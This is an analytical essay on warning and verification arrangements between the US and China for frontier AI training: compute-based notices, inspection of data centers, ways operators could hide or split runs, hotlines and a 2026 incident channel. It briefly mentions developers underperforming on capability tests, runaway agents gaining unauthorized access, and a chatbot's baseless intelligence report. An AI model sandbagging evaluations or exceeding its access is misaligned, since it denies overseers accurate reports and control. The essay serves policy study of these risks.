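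So the rule needs a second threshold, for additions. The EU treats a company that modifies another's model as the developer of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit for further training of existing models at a tenth of the limit for new ones. For a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third would be about 19 days of further work on the example cluster. If the limit for new models were 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of it would be about three days. DeepSeek's step to R1 took roughly a third of V3's compute, close to the European limit and about ten times the 10²³ FLOP that the draft treaty would allow. But the same seven hours of work on the much larger example model would fall far below both thresholds. If a developer runs reinforcement learning more or less continuously, the start date and expected length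 are also much less informative.

A developer can also split a run among several sites. If the rule applies to each data center separately, ten sites with 10,000 chips each could do the work of the example cluster, minus some communication losses, without any of them passing the threshold. Splitting is not a problem with an honest developer if the rule covers the whole run and the notice lists every site. Barnett is more concerned with developers that hide their runs, and suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, limiting their memory, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data flows between them. He concedes that a competent adversary might evade the search for suspicious flows.

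Even if everybody is honest, better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year from now, or ten days on the example cluster. At the high end, it would take 1.7 × 10²⁴, or twelve hours. An annual review of the threshold might be enough at the low rate but would be useless at the high one, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Developers can also improve a model's results without further training by letting it work longer on each problem.

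A compute threshold can miss strong models trained in small runs. This is a bigger problem for a safety regulator, which needs to catch every dangerous model, than for a government that wants to explain a building that alarms other states. Foreign analysts first see construction, power lines and cooling equipment, which depend on the amount of compute rather than on what the model can do. A compute threshold therefore covers most of the activity likely to cause a false alarm. It is much less useful for reassuring a rival that fears a real breakthrough, and each strong model from a small run will make the absence of a notice less reassuring.

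### Reporting abilities instead

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for notification and closer testing. EU law already lets the Commission place a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP under the same duties as models above that threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Two governments could also agree to notify each other when a model passed certain tests, for example by finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help.

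Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability but point out that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Shoker and colleagues observe that testers often discover new capabilities only through further evaluation after training. By then it may be too late for a rival to stop the model.

Developers could get around part of this by testing the copies of a model that they save during a run and sending a notice when one passes an agreed level. This would be much more informative to a worried rival than a FLOP count. But it would also reveal how strong a state is in a field such as cyber operations and how fast it is improving, which is what states least like to reveal. A developer could keep its scores low by putting little effort into the tests, and the rival would find that difficult to prove. Reporting only a broad band, such as the second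 of four, would protect some secrets but lead to more argument about where the bands begin.

A third possible trigger is the automation of AI research. Barnett singles out models that can do this work because running them could bring rapid progress in algorithms without a large training run to announce. A notice might be due when AI systems carry out more than an agreed share of a developer's research or use more than an agreed share of its compute. The share of compute is easier to measure. The share of research is more relevant, but it depends on the developer's own judgment about who did the work.

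Such a notice might be the most relevant warning a state could give, but I would not expect it to calm anyone. It would reveal how quickly a developer expects to pull ahead, and it would go out when a rival was most likely to think it was running out of time.

An agreement can use both compute and capability to decide what states must report. The notice before a run would depend on planned compute, which the developer knows in advance, and the duty to report changes would cover test results that surprised the developer. Some other arrangement would still have to cover progress made without large runs.

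### A date to beat

Military planners would probably object that any such notice helps an attacker. In the example, Beijing learns where the chips are, when the run starts and that the finished weights should exist by late April. A government that had been putting off a decision about whether to strike now has a target and a deadline. Missile launch notices carry no comparable risk, because hardly anyone would gain by bombing a missile test, whereas a training run keeps its hardware in one place for weeks.

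The usual reply is that the rival may find out anyway. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably locate sites a tenth as large. On this view, a rival would still discover an unannounced site, perhaps halfway through the run, and would have to guess the run's purpose and finishing date with less time left to ask.

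The reply is convincing about the site but less so about the dates. A satellite can show that a building is drawing a great deal of power, but not that the training run inside will end on April 29. A government that has already decided it cannot tolerate the model would learn from the notice a date that its spies might have struggled to get.

The sender can somewhat reduce the risk that its notice helps an attacker time a strike. It can give the length of the run as a range, or store copies of the partly trained model elsewhere so that a strike near the deadline achieves less. But a vaguer notice is harder to check, so it reassures other states less. Continuous reinforcement learning makes the dates in a notice less informative, and therefore less useful to an attacker. If the model keeps improving for months after the main run, the end of that run is not the last chance to stop it.

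Whether a state should send the notice then depends on how it expects its rival to react. If the rival is likely to attack any frontier training run once it knows the schedule, the state would do better to keep the schedule secret.

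## How could outsiders check the declared sites?

A government that receives notice of a training run still has to decide whether to believe it. Radar can confirm notice of a missile launch within minutes, but a training run produces only a file and ends without any obvious outward sign.

Nuclear inspectors could sometimes settle such doubts with an instrument. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors told the missiles apart with a detector that measured the neutrons they gave off. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because no method can reliably identify a harmful system before it does harm. Instruments at a data center can at best establish what the machines computed.

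That may be enough for a warning arrangement. Most research on checking AI sites assumes a treaty that limits AI, under which a state must prove that it isn't breaking the limits anywhere. A state that wants to explain an alarming building only has to prove what the building is being used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that narrow claims like this need fewer checks. For a full treaty, inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work is real, that it meets the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centers exist. The system is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a state that cheats will look for the one most likely to miss it.

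The main methods differ a great deal in speed and readiness:

| Method | What it can detect | How soon | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and outside power data | Construction, heat, rough size | Months before the first run | Only what shows from outside | In use; needs no consent |
| Chip inventory | Missing or extra chips | Days per site | Number and type of chips | Could start at once, with consent |
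| On-site inspection | Hidden rooms, tampering, conflicting accounts from staff | Days, once inspectors are inside | Layout, security, staff | Could start at once, with consent |
| Network monitoring | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Hours to days, once devices are in place | Patterns of work, perhaps data | Simple versions in months to two years |
| Proof of computation | A false account of a run | Days to months | Code and data, inside a trusted cluster | Pilot projects only |

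### From outside the fence

According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), satellites show the rough scale of a data center, and other sources may give an approximate idea of its hardware, but outsiders can't see most details of the work inside.

Outsiders could learn slightly more from a site's power use. In a large training run thousands of chips work in step, while customer traffic rises and falls over the day, so a record of the site's power draw might show which one it is handling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart before he worked on the draft treaty, treats this inference as hard to make when a government is trying to defeat it. An operator could run dummy calculations to disguise the pattern. The inference would be easier if the operator let inspectors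 see its code for a while, because they could then learn how known jobs affect the power draw.

Sensors inside the building allow a more exact comparison. Inspectors work out how much time and power the declared jobs should take and compare this with the readings. If a job runs more slowly than expected, or the chips draw more power than it needs, something else may be running. Baker and colleagues warn that the method has wide error bars. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100 chips train a model for 60 days and perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the inspectors' estimate is off by 10 percent, the owner could hide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of other work, nearly seven times what DeepSeek used for V3. Even a 1 percent error would leave room for about twice the computation that turned V3 into R1. Sensors can therefore confirm that a site is mostly doing what its owner claims, but they can't rule out a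 smaller secret run.

### Counting chips and walking the floor

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. They would visit the site, compare the hardware with the owner's list, and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unseen.

They would not have to look at every chip. Suppose the owner lists the serial numbers of 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. The inspectors pick 300 numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are there is

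0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so they have about a 95 percent chance of discovering the removal. A small team could probably do this in a few days. The same sample would catch a removal of only 100 chips about a quarter of the time.

The calculation assumes that the owner can't pass off a cheap chip as a missing one. Some protection against this already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes how a chip can prove electronically that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates. Future chips might also confirm their location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be near the server. This would spare the owner a visit and could reveal only the chip's general area. But a thief who extracted the secret key the chip uses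 to sign its replies could have another machine answer in its place.

On-site inspectors can find things that an inventory would miss. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear plants during construction, partly to make sure that they contain no hidden rooms or piping, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers. Inspectors could also interview staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large secret project has many potential witnesses. Interviews and whistleblower programs need little preparation, but a government could limit secret work to a few loyal people and monitor them. Fewer people will need to know about such work as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

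During visits, inspectors also learn things that the agreement does not cover, such as how the owner guards the building. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompanied inspectors at all times. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that a later request for access does not also put military secrets at risk.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, relies heavily on on-site inspectors. Initially, they would have continuing physical access to the chips, and their first task would be to determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Meanwhile, the coalition behind the treaty would develop tamper-resistant features for the chips, which would reduce the number of visits.

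### Watching the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, which produces heavy traffic inside the data center. A *network tap* copies a random sample of this traffic so that analysts can compare it with what the declared job should produce. To cover all the traffic, the taps would have to sit on the connections between individual chips. Manufacturers often package those connections with the chips, so adding taps there would require redesigning the hardware. Taps farther out are simpler but miss some of the traffic. The owner must also leave the traffic unencrypted or hand over a key, and either could help a spy.

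Inspectors could limit a site's data traffic without reading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very narrow connection to the outside. That connection can carry text answers to customers, but it is too narrow for the data that groups would have to exchange in a large training run. Nobody has to see any code, and a state whose new data center does serve chatbots might accept the limit fairly easily. The limit is probably less effective against reinforcement learning, because a model attempting problems during training looks a lot like one answering customers.

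Estimates differ on how soon monitoring devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install external monitoring devices after as little as several months of concentrated effort. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one type of secure processor for monitoring existing chips in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expect evaders to get around such devices until research has made substantial progress. They add that precise results might require one device per chip, or millions in total. Both sides would also need to make sure the devices were not being used to spy, for example by agreeing on simple, published designs and dismantling a random sample.

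It seems possible to install simple taps at a handful of declared sites within a few months, but a system that could withstand a determined government across a whole country would take much longer.

### Proving a computation

The most demanding check is to repeat part of the training. While a model trains, the owner's machines produce *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that each correspond to one piece of data without revealing it. The owner sends these strings to the inspectors and keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose segments of the run at random, and the owner supplies the code, data and saved copies of the model for those segments. A separate cluster that both sides trust repeats the calculations and checks whether the results roughly match the owner's. The owner cannot substitute a harmless run afterward, because its data would not match the strings. An owner could still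 fake results in some cases, and researchers are working on tests to catch this.

Repeating 1 percent of the example run would require about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 60 days on 1,000 H100s. If the inspectors started only when the run ended, they would get their result two months after the model was finished. To get it sooner, they would have to work alongside the run or use a much larger cluster. With 10,000 H100s, the job would take six days.

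The trusted cluster might stand in a neutral country, where both sides could inspect and guard it. Programs running on it would examine the owner's code and output only a verdict. Harack and colleagues think each side might insist on the right to erase or destroy the computers' memory if it feared a raid. They acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

Commercial technology can already do part of this checking. *Confidential computing* seals data and a program inside a protected part of a chip, so the parties see only the agreed result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit, in which each could keep its own data private. He considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against the United States or China.

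Past security failures support his caution. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in similar Intel and AMD products in 2024. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A protected chip is also only as trustworthy as its maker, so Beijing would have to rely on Nvidia's designs and Washington on Huawei's, unless each had a way to examine the other's.

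In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Harack wrote in April 2026 that a robust verification system still needed a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Until such a system exists, a government worried about a rival's training run would have to rely mostly on satellites, chip counts and site visits.

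### Joint teams or a third party

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles directly, while the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities on behalf of its members. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI.

Inspectors from a neutral body would probably get better access than a rival state's. Baker and colleagues expect a state to trust them more, because a rival's inspectors might steal information or tamper with equipment. But a neutral body takes longer to set up and has no spies or satellites of its own. The IAEA, for example, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

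A joint team helps because each government believes its own people. A Chinese general is more likely to accept that an American site is harmless if a Chinese engineer has inspected it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for this by supporting separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. But either government can end such inspections. American and Russian inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty lasted almost six more years.

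Joint teams also report faster than the IAEA does. Each government could have its inspectors' findings the same day and raise an alarm without anyone else's approval. At the IAEA, findings go from the inspectors to the director general and then to a board of 35 member governments. In 1993 the board declared North Korea in breach of its obligations about seven weeks after the director general had demanded a special inspection. It made a formal finding against Iran in September 2005, more than three years after the public exposure of a secret enrichment plant in August 2002. Even a seven-week delay would take up most of a 60-day training run.

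But a rival that can raise an alarm alone can also do so in bad faith, and other countries would discount its claim. Under the draft treaty, the executive council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so the accused country would be one of its two members. Who can formally declare a violation matters because the declaration could become a pretext for a strike. Baker and colleagues include "cyber or kinetic attacks" among the possible responses to a serious violation, though they hope that the threat alone would deter violations.

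Leaks are a risk with either kind of inspector. A neutral body's staff might leak to any of several countries, while any leak from a joint team would go to the country that the owner fears most. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be erased. Their mildest remedy is to bar inspectors from working for governments or important AI companies for some years. The most extreme, which they consider unworkable in most circumstances, is for inspectors who have seen the most sensitive material to live in isolation for years.

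Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Dividing the work by sensitivity would make sense for a warning arrangement. Joint teams could count chips and visit buildings, since those tasks need speed and expose less to theft, while a neutral body could run the cluster that handles code. Either government could raise a question on its own, but it would have to attach the factual record that both sides' inspectors had signed.

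### Sites that nobody declared

Clean inspections of the declared sites are very little evidence about the rest of the country, because a state would hide a secret project elsewhere. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Iraq was running a secret weapons program at the time, partly in other buildings of the same complex, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the war.

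Secret buildings are difficult to find, and training methods that spread a run over many small sites make the search harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips. Few companies can make advanced chips. According to Harack and colleagues, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture. If inspectors know how many chips a country has received, they can count the ones they find and ask about the rest.

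The difference between the number of chips a country has and the number inspectors find must be small to be reassuring. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If a country had two million chips and inspectors found 95 percent of them, 100,000 would be missing, enough for the whole example cluster. Some of those would have broken down, and others would have gone to buyers who kept no records. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so the Americans could not work out China's total from TSMC's sales.

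Outsiders would need other evidence to find hidden sites. The operator of a hidden site still has to buy electricity, transformers and cooling equipment and employ technicians, and the site gives off heat. Baker and colleagues observe that efforts to hide a site can also expose it. A state could put a data center underwater, out of sight of satellites, but it might then need help from one of the few companies that have built one, and that company's employees might reveal the project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which a team works out how a cheat would evade the checks. Two governments could hold such exercises before they relied on any of these methods.

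Scher and colleagues would combine many of these sources, including chip sales, mandatory reports, power records, intelligence and whistleblowers. Their draft agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would make evidence much easier to interpret, because any unlisted cluster would break the agreement and inspectors would not have to establish what it was for. But it would also bring thousands of ordinary companies and universities under inspection, far more than a warning arrangement between two governments could justify.

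Checks also work only if suspicions lead to visits. The draft allows *challenge inspections*, which are visits to suspect sites that the state has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right, but no member used it in the first 25 years. Governments may have feared being wrong or facing a similar demand in return. A government that has found a hidden site through espionage has a further reason to keep quiet, because revealing what it knows may expose its sources, and it might prefer to prepare an attack in secret.

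### Is a list of sites a list of targets?

The military planners' objection to notices also applies to a list of declared sites, because the list gives a rival the coordinates of the country's most important data centers. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same danger. They rate information about who owns chips and where they are as much less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and they think deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk.

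The Cold War comparison is weaker than it looks. Many American and Soviet missiles sat in hardened silos, and others were on submarines that could not be located from a list, so neither side could use the other's coordinates to disarm it. Data centers are relatively few and are not hardened, so a list of their locations would be more useful to an attacker. Inspection does not prevent attacks, as the 2025 strikes on Iran's inspected nuclear facilities showed.

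A complete, verified list of sites would remove a good reason not to attack. Without one, an attacker that knows of three sites has to worry about a fourth where the rival could continue the project. The better the inspectors are at ruling out hidden sites, the more confident an attacker can be of hitting everything that matters. The usual answer, that satellites can find the big sites anyway, doesn't address this problem.

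A state could reduce the danger without giving up the list. It could store backup copies of a model at unlisted sites with no large cluster. For military computers, Harack and colleagues propose research on data centers in containers, which inspectors would examine before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location. The two sides could also promise not to attack anything on the list. India and Pakistan have had a similar arrangement for more than thirty years.

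### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

In the early 1980s there were reports that India was considering an attack on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, similar to Israel's attack on Osirak. In December 1985 Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, and Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's president, agreed verbally that neither country would attack the other's nuclear facilities. Their governments took three more years to put this in writing, during which a huge Indian military exercise brought the two armies close to war. The foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on December 31, 1988, and it took effect in January 1991.

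In a very short text, each country promises not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other. The promise covers power and research reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and places that store significant amounts of radioactive material. Every January 1, each side gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. The agreement provides for no inspectors or penalties, and the governments keep the lists secret.

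India and Pakistan exchanged their first lists of nuclear sites on January 1, 1992. Each side reportedly thought that the other had left out an enrichment plant. Neither could check, but they kept exchanging lists, including in January 2002, when hundreds of thousands of troops faced each other across the border, and after the Mumbai attacks of 2008 and the air strikes of 2019.

By May 1998 India and Pakistan had exchanged lists seven times, but the agreement hadn't ended the fear of an attack. On the night before its first nuclear tests that month, Pakistan summoned India's high commissioner and claimed to have information that India was about to strike its nuclear installations. India denied it, and no attack came.

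The hardest test was in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended the treaty governing the Indus rivers, and Pakistan claimed the right to suspend its other agreements with India. From May 7 to May 10, the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft. India hit the air base at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where many analysts believe Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. Rumors spread that India had struck the hills and caused a radiation leak. An Indian air marshal denied the strike on the hills, and the IAEA said it knew of no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. On January 1, 2026, the two governments exchanged their lists for the 35th year in a row.

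The promise appears to have held through several crises and one short war in which the Indian and Pakistani air forces chose targets deep inside each other's country. It is much harder to show that the promise is why neither side attacked the other's listed sites. Both countries have had nuclear weapons for most of the time it has been in force, and each could expect an attack on the other's reactors to bring a similar attack on its own. Fallout from a damaged reactor could also drift back over the attacker. No public document shows that planners in either country removed a target because it was listed, and since the lists are secret, outsiders can't compare them with what the air forces bombed.

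The list may have been most useful for avoiding accidents. Pilots and planners who want to spare a nuclear site have to know where it is, and in a war with hundreds of missiles and drones, they could hit one by mistake even if neither side intends to break its promise. American and Chinese commanders could use a list of data centers in the same way, but a promise not to attack the listed sites would be harder to keep. Bombing a data center releases no radiation, and a government that feared the model inside might see the building as the most important target in the country.

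## Would a hotline carry the right message in time?

India and Pakistan exchange their lists of nuclear sites once a year, and even a quick inspection takes days. A government that detects something alarming needs a faster way to ask about it. Hotlines exist for this, and governments have used them for more than sixty years.

### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff spent nearly twelve hours receiving and decoding one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. A second letter with tougher terms followed before the White House had answered the first. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

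The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it at the end of August. It connected teleprinters, not telephones. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other, so leaders could study a text instead of having to respond to a voice. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and was cut by accident several times, once by a Finnish farmer with a plow. In 1971 the governments agreed to add satellite links, which made the line much more reliable.

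The hotline's first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled that the American end was in the Pentagon and that he had to have it extended to the White House when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent his first message. Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft toward it. Soviet leaders could have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the planes were only going to investigate, and Soviet ships shadowing the American fleet could watch what the planes did.

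Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn of Soviet military action if Israel did not stop advancing in Syria. Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast, and a ceasefire took hold that day. Historians can't establish how much the hotline contributed, since neither leader wanted a war and their diplomats were also talking at the United Nations. The *Liberty* message is still good evidence that a hotline can correct a specific misunderstanding within hours, if the receiver can check the sender's claim.

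A closer precedent for AI came in 2013, when Washington and Moscow agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for messages about serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this channel shortly before the 2016 election to warn Russia not to interfere. Russia received the warning but continued to deny that it had done anything.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. President Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week.

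On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials could not get their Chinese military contacts to answer the phone, and about twelve hours passed before a senior Chinese diplomat met the American ambassador.

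Some of that silence was probably organizational. It was a Sunday, the two militaries had no direct line of their own, and Chinese officials had good reason not to talk to Americans before their leaders settled on a position.

The balloon episode of 2023 is easier to interpret. The American and Chinese defense ministries had set up a secure telephone link fifteen years earlier. On February 4 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. The link was working, but China declined the call. Its defense ministry said a few days later that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

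Engineers can fix a technical failure with a second cable. A duty officer with permission to give a provisional answer might have shortened the silence of 2001. Neither would have helped in 2023, when Beijing refused the call to show displeasure. Beijing may also want American commanders to feel some uncertainty near its coasts, for the same reason it resists an agreement on launch notices.

An agreement could require each side to acknowledge a message within, say, an hour and give a first answer within a day. A government could break that promise, but the sender would know that the silence was deliberate.

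### The proposal of September 2026

The US-China channel for AI incidents came out of trade talks. The two governments held one official round of AI talks under President Biden, in May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

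At a September 20 meeting in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. American negotiators kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has pressed to reopen that issue. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

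Bessent gave the television network CNBC more detail, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He spoke of an emergency line and of protocols that would give the two sides a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) and hackers who do not work for any state.

*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces the proposal to a near miss at sea. Two days before the Manhattan talks, CNN had reported that an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran that spring. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis.

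The commentary infers the connection from the order of the dates, and neither government has confirmed it. The episode also doesn't fit an incident channel well, because the Americans didn't know they had an AI incident to report until the senior analyst intervened. A hotline would have helped only if someone had used it to ask Beijing about the cargo.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

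Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening. According to the lines quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

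The Chinese version, published a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same, but it uses "AI" instead of "SI" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Each government's entire public commitment on the incident channel is one sentence long. Separately, the Chinese version records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

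China's commerce ministry added that He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue within the existing framework for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two men counted their September discussion as the first session and promised another before the end of November.

A narrow channel of this kind is closer to what Washington wanted than to what Beijing usually asks for, which is broad international rules on AI under the United Nations. Asked whether the new mechanism followed the American approach, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated the call for UN rules and said China was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

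In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent again described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

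Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 anyway. Global Times (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel. The Chinese readout also included promises of an action plan for the relationship and more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

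After the meeting, US officials announced more than the Chinese texts contain. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

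The promised second session of the dialogue was to be held separately from the leaders' meeting. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report published shortly after the summit, gives November 27 as the date both sides had confirmed for the session. Officials were still settling the agenda, the participants and the topics. Published accounts from those days do not establish whether the session took place or produced any rules for the channel.

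### What would trigger a call?

The published sentences do not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash would count.

Experts disagree about how low to set the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Beijing would surely want to hear about an agent that quietly copied files from a Chinese ministry, but that incident would meet Triolo's test and perhaps not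 Chan's.

A low threshold could produce many alerts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day, according to Huxiu. Most of these would have been too small to interest a foreign government, but somebody would have to sort them. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants news of anything that affects nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

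According to Huxiu, it is still unsettled who judges whether a threat to national security is serious, and Beijing objects to Washington defining that alone. The concern is reasonable, because if each government applied its own threshold, the Americans might report only what embarrassed nobody and then accuse China of hiding something when it did the same. A short list of agreed examples would probably help more than an abstract definition. The list could start with cases both governments have already seen, so neither would have to guess what they looked like.

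### Who would answer, and what then?

Bessent runs the American side of the dialogue, but the Treasury has no special knowledge of runaway software. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation in the earlier AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trade officials do have an advantage, since they talk to each other often and their leaders listen to them.

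Their involvement could also let the next trade dispute disrupt the channel. So far the AI dialogue has survived American accusations in September that six Chinese companies had copied American models, and the two sides set a date despite the new chip rules in November. But the two governments have not yet had to use the channel during a serious crisis, when one of them might want to punish the other.

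The people at each end of the hotline would also need to understand what they were told and have the power to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where people who know how to test advanced models often lack political authority and the officials who have it can't assess the models. It lists nine agencies and offices with something to contribute on the American side alone. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

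Neither government has published a response time or any duty that follows an alert. The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, which contained the first promise of launch notices, did set such duties. If an accident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, the state that owned the weapon had to tell the other side immediately and do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information.

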